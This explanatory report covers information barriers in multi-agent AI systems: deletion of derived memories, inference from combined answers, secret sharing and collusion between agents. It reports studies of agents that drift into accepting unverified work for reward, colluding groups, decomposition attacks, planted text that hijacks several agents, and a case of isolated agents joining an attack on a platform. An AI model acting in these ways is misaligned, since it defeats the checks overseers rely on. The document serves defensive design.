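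Agents could also fetch a note by its identification number, but this route had a different fault. The service identified the agent but then checked only whether the note belonged to the same customer, so an agent without permission to read across teams could open another team's note. Margalit and colleagues reported the fault, and the service's operator fixed it the next day. In a retest, agents without the permission opened none of 36 notes from other teams, and agents with it opened all 36. At the advisory firm, Oil A and Oil B would share a customer account, so checking only the customer would not keep them apart.

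Labels also have to persist from one request to the next. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that saves an invoice on Monday and pays it on Tuesday. An attacker who changed the account number on Monday can collect the money on Tuesday unless the invoice is still marked as untrusted. SPA stores each result with its label and shows the planning model only a description of the result. In tests with several linked requests, 0.2% of attacks succeeded.

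The checks also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack, from 62.5% to 35.3%. The main cause was the rule against basing trusted actions on outside data. Lost memories explain little of the drop, because the agent still retrieved the stored result it needed in 89.9% of cases, compared with 95.4% without the checks. A barrier that only keeps clients apart doesn't need the rule about outside data, so it would probably interfere with less work.

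### Deleting a fact and everything derived from it

Resetting Monday's session empties its context, but the summary and the note about the northern field stay in the store. Deleting Oil A's original plan doesn't remove them either. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) measured how much of a deleted fact remained in summaries. Deleting only the original record was statistically no different from deleting nothing. Three other methods removed the fact completely in every setting tested: rewriting the summary from the remaining records, deleting the summary, and replacing it with a marker showing that something was removed.

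Existing memory systems seldom erase information completely. According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), most systems that "forget" only lower the rank of old records, so the right query can still find them. Systems that let a user delete a memory usually remove the copy the user can see but leave the summaries and search entries made from it.

Searching the store for the secret's wording won't find every copy. One test in *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) keeps a secret as three separate parts, so the complete text appears nowhere, but a model could put it back together. The firm needs a list of each item's sources, which the system has to record when it writes the item.

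A broad list of sources can lead the firm to delete too much. In an example from *Forget the Lineage*, a user tells an agent a new door code on Monday, and that evening the agent writes a summary and a separate fact about the code. The system lists all of Monday's messages as sources for both. If the user later asks it to forget any one of those messages, deleting everything recorded as derived from that message would remove both the summary and the door code. Rewriting the summary without the deleted message keeps the rest, but requires another run of the model.

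Deletion also can't take back information that has already left the store. If Oil B's agent has advised someone at Oil B, the firm can delete the note, but Oil B still has the information. *GATEMEM* tests only whether an assistant reveals a deleted fact when asked, so a good result doesn't show that the fact is gone from the databases, caches or model.

### Model weights and the RealPage settlement

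A firm can't filter or delete an individual fact in a model's weights, because training mixes what the model learns from many documents. The firm can still decide what goes into the training data and who may use the model, and it can retrain the model without the plan.

A US competition case dealt with this problem in a simpler kind of model. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) alleges that the company used competing landlords' confidential data, such as signed leases and renewal offers, both to train its models and to calculate recommendations. A landlord could therefore benefit from rivals' data without seeing it. Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, reported in May that a federal judge had approved a settlement. RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing, and North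 Carolina's own case was still active when WSOC-TV reported the approval.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) treats running RealPage's software and training it as separate problems. When the software calculates a rent, a barrier at retrieval lets it use public data and the landlord's own confidential data but, with narrow exceptions, not other landlords' confidential data. RealPage also may not show landlords their rivals' data, "regardless of form, aggregation, anonymization, or age", with limited exceptions. This is stricter than the Brewer-Nash model, which lets everyone read sanitised data.

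The settlement lets RealPage train models on rivals' data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from a lease still in force. RealPage may use rivals' rents to train only one model, which predicts whether a tenant will renew after the landlord has approved an offer. The current models may not distinguish areas smaller than a state, which should make it harder for them to pass on what landlords charge in one city. RealPage must also retrain any model whose training data broke these rules. A monitor will check compliance for three years.

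The age limit works because rental data go out of date. The Justice Department noted that 12 months is the most common length for a US lease and that only about 7% run longer. But an oil company's exploration plans could stay sensitive for many years, so a firm couldn't wait a year and then train on them. The legal question also remains open, because the parties settled without a trial, and the department said suitable limits depend on the industry.

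RealPage's models forecast supply and demand for flats, and retraining them is a much smaller job than retraining a large language model. An advisory firm should therefore decide how to keep clients' data separate before it trains a model. It can train a separate model for each client, or it can keep client files out of training and let agents retrieve them when needed. With retrieval, the enforcement point can still refuse a request and the firm can still delete a file.

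## Testing whether separate answers reveal a protected fact

A secret can come out even if every agent in a system keeps to its own rule, because someone can combine their answers. Brewer and Nash left this problem out of their model, saying that inference was not their subject, and assumed that sanitisation works. Their theorem that sanitised data may flow anywhere depends on that unchecked assumption.

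Sanitised figures that are safe separately can reveal a protected fact when combined. Suppose a firm with five oil clients lets all its agents see the clients' average production cost, €42 a barrel. One client leaves, and the firm releases a new average of €40 for the other four. The Brewer-Nash rules let every agent read both averages. If no client's costs have changed, an agent can work out that the departed client's cost was €50, because the five costs added up to €210 and the remaining four add up to €160.

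A firm should therefore check each new sanitised release against earlier ones and against whatever its readers can look up. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) cites work by Li in which AI agents linked anonymised interviews to particular people through individually permitted web searches.

### Three tables and one customer's health

Suppose a pharmacy has three agents, and each can read one small table.

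| Agent | What its table contains |
|---|---|
| Accounts | Customer 101 is John, 102 is Maria and 103 is Amir |
| Orders | Customer 101 bought a blood pressure monitor, 102 a glucose meter and 103 sun cream |
| Products | A blood pressure monitor suggests heart trouble, a glucose meter suggests diabetes and sun cream suggests nothing |

An employee asks the accounts agent for John's customer number and gets 101. The orders agent replies that customer 101 bought a blood pressure monitor, and the products agent replies that this suggests heart trouble. Matching tables on the values they share is called a join, and here it gives:

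John → 101 → blood pressure monitor → probable heart trouble

The accounts agent disclosed no medical information, and the orders agent disclosed no names. The danger comes from combining names with individual orders. The products table adds little, because most people and any capable language model can identify the purpose of a blood pressure monitor without it. A policy that forbade only the combination of all three tables would therefore still allow names to be linked to orders.

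Labels that list permitted readers don't solve this problem either. The employee may read each of the three tables, so the label on the combined result lets them read it too. *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey of privacy in AI agents (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), describes information-flow control as the mechanism best matched to leaks from combined answers. But in the pharmacy, it would prevent the leak only if the policy had a separate rule for names combined with orders.

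### Can the agents prevent it themselves?

In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) tested whether agents could recognise a dangerous series of questions and refuse to answer. They wrote 119 scenarios like the pharmacy one. In one of them, separate agents hold customers' names, purchases and insurance claims. The claims show that John has no diagnosed heart condition, so his purchases suggest he is worried about an undiagnosed one. The scenarios include both harmless and sensitive conclusions, and reaching either kind requires answers from several agents.

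The questioner was an AI agent running the Qwen3-32B model, and the researchers gave it a correct plan. In one plan, about employees who had flown to Honolulu at the company's expense, the questioner was to find their employee numbers in its own travel notes, then ask one agent how the flights were paid for, another for names and departments, and a third for approvals. The questioner didn't have to work out whom to ask, so the results are close to a worst case for that model, though a stronger model might still phrase its questions more persuasively.

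The agents under questioning used several defences. In the first, plain reasoning, each agent thought step by step about the query and its own table, without knowing which combinations were sensitive. In the second, each agent knew the sensitive combination and the earlier queries, and tried to guess the questioner's goal. In the third, a joint vote, the agents shared their records of the questioner's queries and the answers, and any one of them could block a reply.

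Each cell in the table shows the percentage of sensitive conclusions the questioner failed to reach, followed by the percentage of harmless conclusions it reached.

| Model answering | Plain reasoning | Guessing the aim | Joint vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 31.1 / 68.9 | 88.8 / 57.1 | 86.5 / 70.2 |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | 34.1 / 65.9 | 96.6 / 52.9 | 89.9 / 69.7 |
| GPT-5 | 70.5 / 63.6 | 94.2 / 61.6 | 88.0 / 66.3 |

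Agents that guessed the questioner's aim blocked sensitive conclusions most often, but with Qwen and Gemini they also withheld many harmless answers. The joint vote blocked slightly less, without reducing useful answers compared with plain reasoning. It still let out 10% to 14% of the sensitive conclusions. Patil and colleagues also counted how often a defence blocked the sensitive conclusion in a matched pair and allowed the harmless one. The best result was 61.8%, for the joint vote with Gemini.

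Other results cast doubt on how much the sharing contributed. In one variation, a single agent voted several times and blocked the reply if any vote was against it. With Qwen, this blocked 97.1% of sensitive conclusions and allowed 57.4% of harmless ones, almost the same average as the joint vote. When GPT-5 simply had the list of sensitive combinations and a history of queries, it did about as well as the joint vote, blocking 92.1% and allowing 64.0%. The same information barely helped Qwen or Gemini. For a capable model, information about what is sensitive may therefore matter more than other agents' opinions.

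All three models date from 2025. Newer models would probably detect more of these attempts, but a newer questioner would probably also disguise them better. Patil and colleagues used the same questioner throughout.

### Who may hold the combined record

The joint vote also undermines the separation between the agents. Before the accounts agent can vote on a question about customer 101, it has to see what the orders agent has already told the questioner. Every agent that votes then has both John's customer number and his purchase. Because of the vote, an attacker who hijacked the accounts agent could get answers from the other agents as well as names.

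The record is safer at the enforcement point, which can store the kinds of answer each person has received without the answers themselves. An entry such as "employee 7 has received names" is enough for a fixed rule to deny that employee access to individual orders. The record still shows who has asked about what, so nobody who works with the accounts or the orders should be able to read it. The compliance department is a reasonable owner, provided it doesn't also direct the agents' work the way the German banks' risk departments set limits for traders.

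Some decisions require checking the text of the answers. A rule based on the kind of answer won't detect that a free-text reply identifies John by his street and age. A language model might, but it needs the earlier replies to assess what the new one adds. For each decision, the firm can start a new model session that has no tools or saved memory and can return only "allow" or "refuse".

Refusals can leak information too. If the orders agent tells an employee that Amir bought sun cream but won't say what John bought, the employee can guess that John's purchase was medical. The system should refuse to disclose any named customer's individual orders, whatever the customer bought.

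A record also helps when the firm adds random errors to figures to disguise them. If each request for Oil A's costs gets a new random error, someone who asks often enough can average the answers to get close to the true figure. A system that stores its first answer can repeat it and reveal nothing more. Similarly, *Adaptive Privacy of Sequential Data Releases Under Collusion* (2026) reports that in experiments with overlapping requests, taking earlier releases into account reduced the total leakage without making the answers less accurate.

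All these checks depend on knowing whose answers to combine, and colluding agents can divide the questions among themselves.

### Later tests and ordinary work

Researchers have repeated only part of the 2025 experiment. *PrivAct* (2026), which trains agents to protect private information, used the same 119 scenarios, with Llama-3.1-8B as the defending model and Qwen3-32B as the questioner. Agents using plain reasoning got both halves of a pair right 42.4% of the time, and replacing some of them with specially trained agents raised this to between 44.3% and 46.3%. With so few scenarios, the improvement could be due to chance. *PrivAct* did not test the joint vote, so the results for that method still come only from the original experiment.

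The 42.4% is surprising because it is about twice what Patil and colleagues found for plain reasoning with Qwen and Gemini, and Llama-3.1-8B is much smaller than Qwen3-32B. These rates probably depend a great deal on the set-up, so a firm shouldn't expect the same percentages in its own system.

A larger study found no leaks of this kind. Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, ran 485 business scenarios with different arrangements of agents. They then checked whether combining two agents' information revealed a protected fact that neither agent had. A language model judge flagged 503 of the 172,949 pairs, but the researchers checked these by hand and rejected them all. In 443 pairs there was no sign of the true fact, and in the other 60 one agent already had it.

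Patil and colleagues built their data so that separate answers would reveal a protected fact when combined, then had a questioner collect those answers. Ogundoyin and Ikram looked at what agents happened to learn during scripted tasks, where there was often no reason for the information to combine that way. They also combined only two agents' information at a time, while some plans in the earlier study needed answers from three. Their result suggests that accidental combinations are rare in ordinary work, but it provides little evidence about what a questioner who knows what to ask could learn.

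Direct leaks were common in the same runs. Even without an attacker, a protected fact reached an unauthorized agent that the researchers had added to the original team in 35% to 50% of scenarios. A firm should stop agents from forwarding secrets before it spends much effort on preventing leaks through combined answers.

However, deliberate attempts can be effective. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* cites an attack that splits a request into harmless-looking subtasks that together break a firm's policy. The attack succeeded 71% of the time across 14 business scenarios.

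### Leakage along a chain of agents

Agents can also combine information without anyone questioning them, when each passes its work to the next. A firm might limit how much each agent's output reveals about that agent's private data, hoping to protect the whole chain. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) studied what such limits guarantee.

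They measured leakage by mutual information, which is the amount by which seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For an output O and a secret S, it is

I(O; S) = H(S) − H(S | O).

H(S) is the uncertainty about the secret before someone sees the output, and H(S | O) is the average uncertainty left afterward. If the secret is equally likely to be yes or no, H(S) is 1 bit. An output that always reveals the secret leaks 1 bit, and an unrelated output leaks 0. A hint that is right 89% of the time leaks about half a bit.

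In a chain of N agents, each agent i has its own secret Sᵢ and produces an output Oᵢ from the previous agent's output, its task data and its secret. Suppose that no output leaks more than εᵢ about its own agent's secret, so that I(Oᵢ; Sᵢ) ≤ εᵢ. Asif and Amiri prove that the final output's leakage about all the secrets together satisfies

I(O_N; S₁, …, S_N) ≤ Σ 2^(N−i) εᵢ, summed over all N agents.

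The proof assumes that the secrets are independent and that an earlier secret can affect later outputs only through the messages passed along the chain. With five agents and a limit of 0.1 bits each, the bound is 3.1 bits. Asif and Amiri take the doubling to mean that leakage from early agents grows as it moves down the chain.

But under the same assumptions, the leakage can't exceed the plain sum of the limits, which is 0.5 bits in this example. With two agents, the final output leaks at most ε₂ about the second agent's secret. Anything it reveals about the first agent's secret must have come through the first output, which leaks at most ε₁, even to someone who knows the second secret. So the total is at most ε₁ + ε₂, and the same argument works for each agent added to the chain. The doubling comes from counting earlier leakage again at each step of the proof.

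Asif and Amiri's experiments don't confirm the doubling either. On medical questions with the LLaMA-7B model, the average estimated leakage per agent rose from 0.49 in chains of two agents to 1.05 in chains of five. But no fixed limit applied to the agents in these runs, and an average per agent doesn't measure the leakage of the whole chain. The experiments give better evidence for the proposed remedy, a training method that penalises leakage at every agent. It cut the averages to 0.06 for two agents and 0.14 for five, but the share of questions answered correctly fell by 6 percentage points.

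More importantly for a barrier, limits on each agent can fail completely if the agents share something besides their messages. Suppose the first agent's secret is a yes or no, and both agents have the same random key, 0 or 1. The first agent reverses its answer if the key is 1 and passes on the result. Without the key, the result reveals nothing about the secret. The second agent uses the key to undo any reversal and outputs the original answer. Neither output reveals anything about its own agent's secret, so both agents would satisfy a limit of zero, yet the final output fully reveals the first agent's secret. The bound doesn't apply because the shared key violates the second assumption.

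In the pharmacy, the customer number works much like that key. Someone who doesn't know that John is customer 101 learns nothing about him from that customer's order. Agents in one firm usually share customer numbers, file names or saved notes, so the firm has to test what their combined outputs reveal.

### A test procedure

*Secure Databases* (1979) gives a simple way to define failure. One set contains everything a user knows, and another contains everything the user must not know. Each answer enlarges the first set, and security fails once the two sets overlap. A firm can look for an overlap in four steps:

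1. Choose the protected facts. The tester writes each one as a question with a definite answer, such as "What condition does John probably have?", and uses invented customers.
2. List the answers each agent may give. The list should include totals, sanitised figures and refusals, along with anything the questioner could already know.
3. Try to derive the protected facts. A program joins all the answers that share a value, adds the results to the list and repeats this until it finds nothing new. A language model then tries to get the same facts by questioning the agents, first with a plan and then without one.
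4. Count the useful answers lost to each restriction that would prevent the derivation.

Answers that merely confirm a guess, such as "Yes, customer 101 is John," are easy to overlook in the second step. In Ogundoyin and Ikram's scripted tests, 25.9% of turns requesting confirmation disclosed the protected fact, compared with no more than 2.7% for any other kind of turn.

In the third step, a person should check every apparent success, since all 503 of the judge's findings in that study were wrong. When a success is real, the tester can remove one answer at a time and try again. The answers the derivation needs form a combination to add to the forbidden list. If the test finds nothing, the answers may still reveal the protected fact, because nobody can list everything an outsider knows. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* describes the problem as unsolved in the general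 case.

For the fourth step, suppose the pharmacy's staff make six kinds of useful request. They look up which customer a number belongs to, warn everyone who bought a faulty glucose meter, and process a return using only the customer number. They also count sales of each product, see which medical conditions account for the most product sales, and check what a product is for.

| Restriction on each employee | Can the employee still work out John's condition? | Useful requests lost |
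|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| Never all three tables | Yes, from names, orders and general knowledge | 0 of 6 |
| No names | No | 2 of 6: account look-ups and warnings |
| No individual orders | No | 2 of 6: warnings and returns |
| Never both names and individual orders | No | 1 of 6: warnings |
| The same, but a program sends the warnings | No | 0 of 6 |

In the last row, the employee tells a program which product is faulty. The program matches the names with the orders, writes to the buyers and reports only that it has finished. The pharmacy has to trust that program with both tables, but it no longer has to give any employee or agent the names matched with the orders.

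The counts treat each request separately. Under the last two rules, an employee who has looked up the owner of account 103 can't then process a return for customer 102, so the pharmacy should also test the sequences of requests that its staff usually make. It could relax the rule to forbid only seeing both the name and the orders of the same customer. But with three customers, an employee who knows Maria's and Amir's numbers can work out that John's is 101, and could then ask for his orders without looking up his name.

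## Allowing for agents that collude

Two employees can get around the pharmacy's rule if one looks up John's customer number, the other looks up what customer 101 bought, and they share what they found. Agents can do the same, so a firm needs to know how many agents would have to cooperate to get past its barrier.

### Adding up a coalition's holdings

A coalition is a set of subjects whose holdings the firm counts together. To test one, the firm lists everything any member has read and every power any member has, then compares the list with its forbidden combinations, as it would for a single agent. A coalition of k agents with holdings H₁ to H_k fails the test if, for some forbidden set F,

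F ⊆ H₁ ∪ H₂ ∪ … ∪ H_k.

Holdings add up in this way because cooperating agents can use each other's knowledge and permissions. An agent that has read a file can pass on its contents, and an agent that can approve payments can approve one on request. But an agent can't pass on its autonomy. If one agent can send messages only after a person confirms them, teaming up with an unattended agent doesn't remove the confirmation. For this test, the advisory firm should therefore merge "sending messages out" and "acting unattended" into a single item, "sending unattended".

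If a forbidden combination has m items, and each item is held whole by at least one agent, then some coalition of m or fewer agents together holds the entire combination, however the holdings are divided. Choosing one holder for each item gives such a coalition, which has fewer than m agents if the same agent is chosen for several items.

Splitting a forbidden pair between any two agents therefore fails if those two collude. Suppose the advisory firm runs six agents. One reads Oil A's files, one reads Oil B's, one browses the web, one sends messages unattended, one prepares payments and one approves them.

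| Forbidden combination | Smallest coalition that holds it | Agents needed |
|---|---|---|
| Both oil companies' files | The two file readers | 2 |
| Preparing and approving payments | The preparer and the approver | 2 |
| A client's files, outside content and unattended sending | A file reader, the browser and the sender | 3 |

No arrangement of whole items can raise these numbers, but a careless one can lower them. For example, if the sending agent also reads incoming mail, it holds outside content too, so two agents are enough for the leak.

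The firm can still protect a pair in other ways. It can keep one of the items away from all agents, for example by having a person approve every payment. It can also stop the two agents from exchanging anything without a check, or make sure that no agent holds the whole item.

### Splitting a credential into shares

Secret sharing splits a credential into shares so that a set number of them can rebuild it but fewer can't. Suppose the credential is the number 7 and any two shares should recover it. The firm picks a straight line that starts at 7, such as 7 + 3x, and gives the agents its values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Two agents with 10 and 13 can see that the line rises by 3 each time, so it must have started at 7. An agent with only the 10 can't tell where the line started, because a line from any starting number could pass through that point. Real systems use much larger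 numbers and a form of arithmetic in which a single share reveals nothing. To require three shares, the firm uses a curve that takes three points to determine.

If five approving agents each have one share and any three can approve a payment, a coalition needs four agents instead of two: three approvers and the agent that prepares payments. More generally, if item i needs tᵢ shares and no agent holds pieces of two different items, the smallest coalition has t₁ + t₂ + … + t_m members. If the same agents hold shares of every item, the smallest coalition is only as large as the largest tᵢ. For example, if the firm also divided the power to prepare payments into five shares and required three of them, the smallest coalition would have six members if five other agents held those shares, but only three if the same five agents did.

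Requiring more shares also makes payments easier to interrupt. If any three of five shares are enough, payments still go through when two agents are down, but if all five are required, one agent's failure stops them. The agents shouldn't rebuild the credential, because any agent that did so would hold the whole credential. Instead, the enforcement point can combine the shares, or the firm can use a signing method in which each agent contributes part of a signature and nobody assembles the key.

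Splitting into shares works for powers but not for most data. An agent can't summarise Oil A's plans from a share that reveals nothing about them, so it needs to read the files themselves, and two colluding agents could still access both oil companies' files.

### Why several agents may fail together

Requiring four agents to collude to breach a barrier, rather than two, helps only if four are harder to corrupt than two. That depends on why the agents collude.

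An outsider may control several agents at once. If three approving agents all read the same invoice, one planted sentence may reach all three. The attacker then needs to write only one document, however many shares the firm requires. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "monoculture collapse" for the failure of agents that share weaknesses because they run on similar models.

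Agents may also pursue a shared goal without any outsider involved, for instance when the same reward or obstacle gives each of them a reason to cooperate. A developer's intention to isolate them may not prevent this. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that in July 2026 about 1,200 agents communicated with one another although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

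Finally, copies of one model may make the same choice without communicating. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) had language models and people play a game in which two players who can't talk try to give the same answer. The models matched 72% of the time and the people 31%. The models also adapted to the aim of the game. They answered "1" in 5.8% of cases when they only had to pick an answer, but in 78.8% when they were trying to match.

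These causes need different defences. Closing the channels between agents makes joint planning harder, but it doesn't stop copies of the same model from making the same choices without communicating, or an outsider from coordinating the agents by contacting each one separately.

### When two reviewers make the same mistake

Suppose the firm adds a second payment reviewer, and each reviewer approves 5% of fraudulent payments. If their errors are independent, both approve a fraudulent payment 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. If the second errs in half the cases where the first does, which can happen without collusion, both approve it 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5% of the time, or ten times as often.

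Measurements suggest that the second case is realistic. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families classify 1,000 pairs of sentences and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If the errors had been independent, all nine models should have been wrong on fewer than one item. They were all wrong on 51. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Kohli converts this into a number of independent votes with the formula

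n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of models and φ the average correlation. For nine models it gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. Even an unlimited number of models with the same correlation would give only 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6 votes.

Two payment reviewers with 5% error rates and that correlation would both be wrong on about 2.1% of payments. This is only a rough guide, because Kohli's models were wrong on about a third of the items, many of which people also disagreed about. The correlation also varied from 0.16 to 0.60 between pairs of models, so the rate of shared errors depends on which two a firm chooses.

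Choosing models by supplier or accuracy is not a reliable way to avoid correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to have more correlated errors. It also found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although nobody had publicly stated a direct relationship between them.

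With three or more reviewers, the firm can't use pairwise figures alone to work out how often they all miss the same payment. Suppose each of three reviewers misses 10 of 100 fraudulent payments, and each pair has 5 misses in common. All three may have missed the same 5 payments, or each pair may have missed a different 5, in which case no payment gets past everyone. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) therefore recommends measuring joint failures directly. It found that 17 models were all wrong on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, while at least one model in a larger group answered each of 130 graduate-level science questions correctly.

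A firm can do this with payments by planting some it knows are fraudulent. If each of two reviewers misses 5% of 200 planted payments and their errors are independent, about one payment should get past both in every two such tests. If five got past both in one test, that would be a sign that the second reviewer is adding little.

### Agents that stop checking each other's work

Reviewers can also start out strict and become lenient together. Two experiments from 2026 studied this with versions of the same game. Two agents repeatedly complete a task each, exchange short messages, and then accept or reject each other's work. The rule is to accept only after reading the other agent's complete work log, but the log is too long to send, so an agent that follows the rule has to reject every time. An episode counts as collusive if both agents accept.

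*PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains why agents drift away from the rule. After each episode, an agent earned 10 points if its verdict matched whether the other's work was correct. The work was correct about 87% of the time, so accepting blindly earned 8.7 points on average, while following the rule earned 1.3. Agents kept notes on this feedback and gradually convinced themselves to accept blindly. With the model Qwen3.6-27B, 65.0% of episodes in a ten-episode interaction were collusive, but the first never was.

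Luo and colleagues then trained the model with a different reward. An agent that had received the full log gained a point for a correct verdict and lost a point for a wrong one. Without the log, an agent scored nothing for rejecting the work and lost a point for accepting it, whether or not the work was correct. Collusion fell to 1.0% of episodes, with no detectable change in how many tasks the agents solved. In a version where the log could be sent, the share of verdicts in which an agent accepted work after receiving the log rose from 40.5% to 50.5%, so the model hadn't just learned to reject everything. The test used only ten task sequences, but the difference is far too large to be explained by the small sample.

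A firm that scores its payment reviewer by results has the same problem. If 99.9% of payments are legitimate, a reviewer that approves everything is right 99.9% of the time. The firm can avoid this by scoring the reviewer on whether it opened the order and the delivery note.

In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) studied what ends collusion once it has begun. Cahyono took 45 pairs of agents that had already accepted each other's unverified work twice, changed one thing and let them continue. The table shows the percentage of later episodes that were collusive.

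| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the reward continues | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Agents told that the reward has stopped | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty for accepting without the log | 66 | 100 | 98 |
| Same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19 | 82 | 86 |
| Reward stopped, past messages deleted | 0 | 100 | 45 |
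| Reward stopped, all memory wiped | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the incentive had surprisingly little effect, and wiping all memory was the only change in the table that worked for every model. But when Cahyono wiped both agents' memory and left the reward in place, collusion returned in 12%, 79% and 16% of the next five episodes.

Replacing one of the agents didn't solve the problem either. Without the reward, the newcomer always followed the rule, but its partner kept accepting unverified work in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model. With the reward, the pair usually colluded again, and did so within five episodes in 69 of the 90 runs where the newcomer was a different model.

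The best remedy was to make the rule possible to follow. When Cahyono let the agents send complete logs and planted faulty work, the agents that had colluded accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. Much of the original behaviour was arguably a sensible response to a rule they couldn't follow, so the original collusion rates may not carry over to a reviewer that can get the evidence it needs. A firm should still check that its reviewers can get that evidence, and a reviewer that rejects everything is a warning that they can't.

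### Larger groups and private channels

In *More than Independent*, Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026) gave a quiz to groups of copies of the same model. Each copy knew some of the answers, and a rule forbade sharing them. Averaged over five models, copies used a forbidden answer in 17% of their chances in groups of 2 and in 56% in groups of 128. In the largest groups, the rate ranged from 13% to 93% across models.

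Tan and colleagues also ran 14 models in groups of 16, with and without the rule. The rule lowered collusion in eight of them. The most striking case was Claude Opus 4.6, which took 55% of its chances to collude without the rule and none with it. But two other models still took 73% and 62% of their chances with the rule. More capable models did not collude more.

Groups that mixed two models colluded less than the average of the two single-model groups, weighted by each model's share of the mixed group. With equal numbers of each model, the difference shrank as the groups grew, from 15 percentage points in groups of 4 to 11 in groups of 8 and 6 in groups of 16.

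A firm can't fully judge a large deployment from a small test. Results from pairs of copies typically predicted collusion in groups of up to 16 to within about 2 points, but in groups of 32 or more, four of the five models colluded more than predicted.

In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied teams of agents that divide up work such as software tickets or hospital patients. They define a coalition as collusive if its choices lower the whole team's score by at least a set amount, compared with normal operation. In their main experiment, they gave two agents in a team a private channel and measured whether the pair did better at the others' expense. The pair's advantage rose in 11 of 19 models when the agents had no instruction to favour each other, and in 15 when they were told to do so.

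The count of 11 is weak evidence by itself, since random variation would produce a rise in about half the models. The comparison with the agents' messages is more useful. A language model that read the private channel gave a clearly higher collusion score to only 2 of the 19 models in the uninstructed runs, so a firm that only reads its agents' messages could miss a coalition that shows up in their actions. Auditing the private channel reduced collusion significantly, as did checking agents' claims against shared records. Coalitions succeeded more reliably when they included the agent that controlled the hospital's shared resources, so such agents are the ones to watch most closely.

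### Drexler's argument that collusion is avoidable

These experiments bear on an older dispute about whether people could have very capable AI systems check one another. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler argued that they could. He considered systems that answer questions and may try to deceive their users. If one system proposes answers and others criticise them, he argued, the deception works only if the critics go along with it.

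Drexler holds that designers can make collusion unlikely. It is harder among many systems with different training, knowledge and roles than among a few similar ones with a shared history, especially if each system makes a single decision without seeing what the others do. It is harder still if one honest member can make the plan fail. A later restatement, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, adds limits on communication. Drexler points out that most of these conditions are good engineering anyway, because varied proposals and independent critics improve the answers.

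Critics reply that systems far more capable than people would notice that they could all do better by cooperating. They wouldn't need the same goals, since both sides can gain from a bargain unless their goals are directly opposed. They might not need to talk either, if each could predict that the others would cooperate on the same terms. The designer would then have blocked every method of collusion except one that nobody had thought of.

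Drexler anticipated much of this. He argued that systems able to infer that similar systems exist would also infer that different ones exist, some acting as judges or competitors, and would see that joint deception was risky. He also quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote that the case for robust collusion rests on many unstated assumptions. The disagreement is about whether a designer can ensure that at least one system gains more by exposing a deception than by joining it. Some people who think this is possible in a large and varied group doubt that it is possible with only two systems, such as one proposer and one critic. Others worry that systems trained to catch deception would have to become skilled at reasoning about it.

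Experiments on current agents can't settle what much more capable systems would do, and even for current agents the evidence on Drexler's conditions is mixed. Limiting memory reduced collusion in Cahyono's tests. So did limiting communication in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), where sellers colluded significantly more when they could talk. Mixing different agents is less dependable. It reduced collusion in Tan and colleagues' quiz, but mixed groups in the auction study weren't always less prone to collusion, and *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about price-setting. The clearest disruption of collusion came in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), when language models faced a completely different kind of pricing algorithm.

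Adding agents had opposite effects in different tasks. In the *Fragility* study, collusion raised prices by 36% with three agents, 11% with four and 3% with five. In the quiz, collusion increased with the number of copies. Drexler's point about honest members probably explains the difference. A price-fixing group fails if one seller undercuts the rest, but a copy in the quiz needed an answer from only one other copy.

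An information barrier faces both situations. If every reviewer has to approve a payment, one honest reviewer can stop a fraud, so adding reviewers helps to the extent that their errors differ. But a single agent that has read Oil A's plans can leak them to Oil B, so each extra agent with access to the plans is another possible source of a leak.

### What each defence costs

| Defence | Mainly protects against | Main cost |
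|---|---|---|
| Fewer shared channels | Agents that plan together or pool secrets | Agents repeat work they could have shared |
| Different models | Copies that choose alike or fall for the same text | More suppliers to pay and test, and perhaps a weaker model |
| Short lives | Habits and planted text that build up in memory | Agents lose useful experience and reread files |
| Joint limits | Any group whose combined holdings or spending the limit covers | Refusals of legitimate work, and a record that every agent depends on |

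A firm can easily close channels that nobody needs, but finding them all is hard. A channel is any place where one agent can leave something that another can read, including shared memory that the firm set up on purpose. Where agents need to exchange work, the firm can route it through the enforcement point, which adds some delay.

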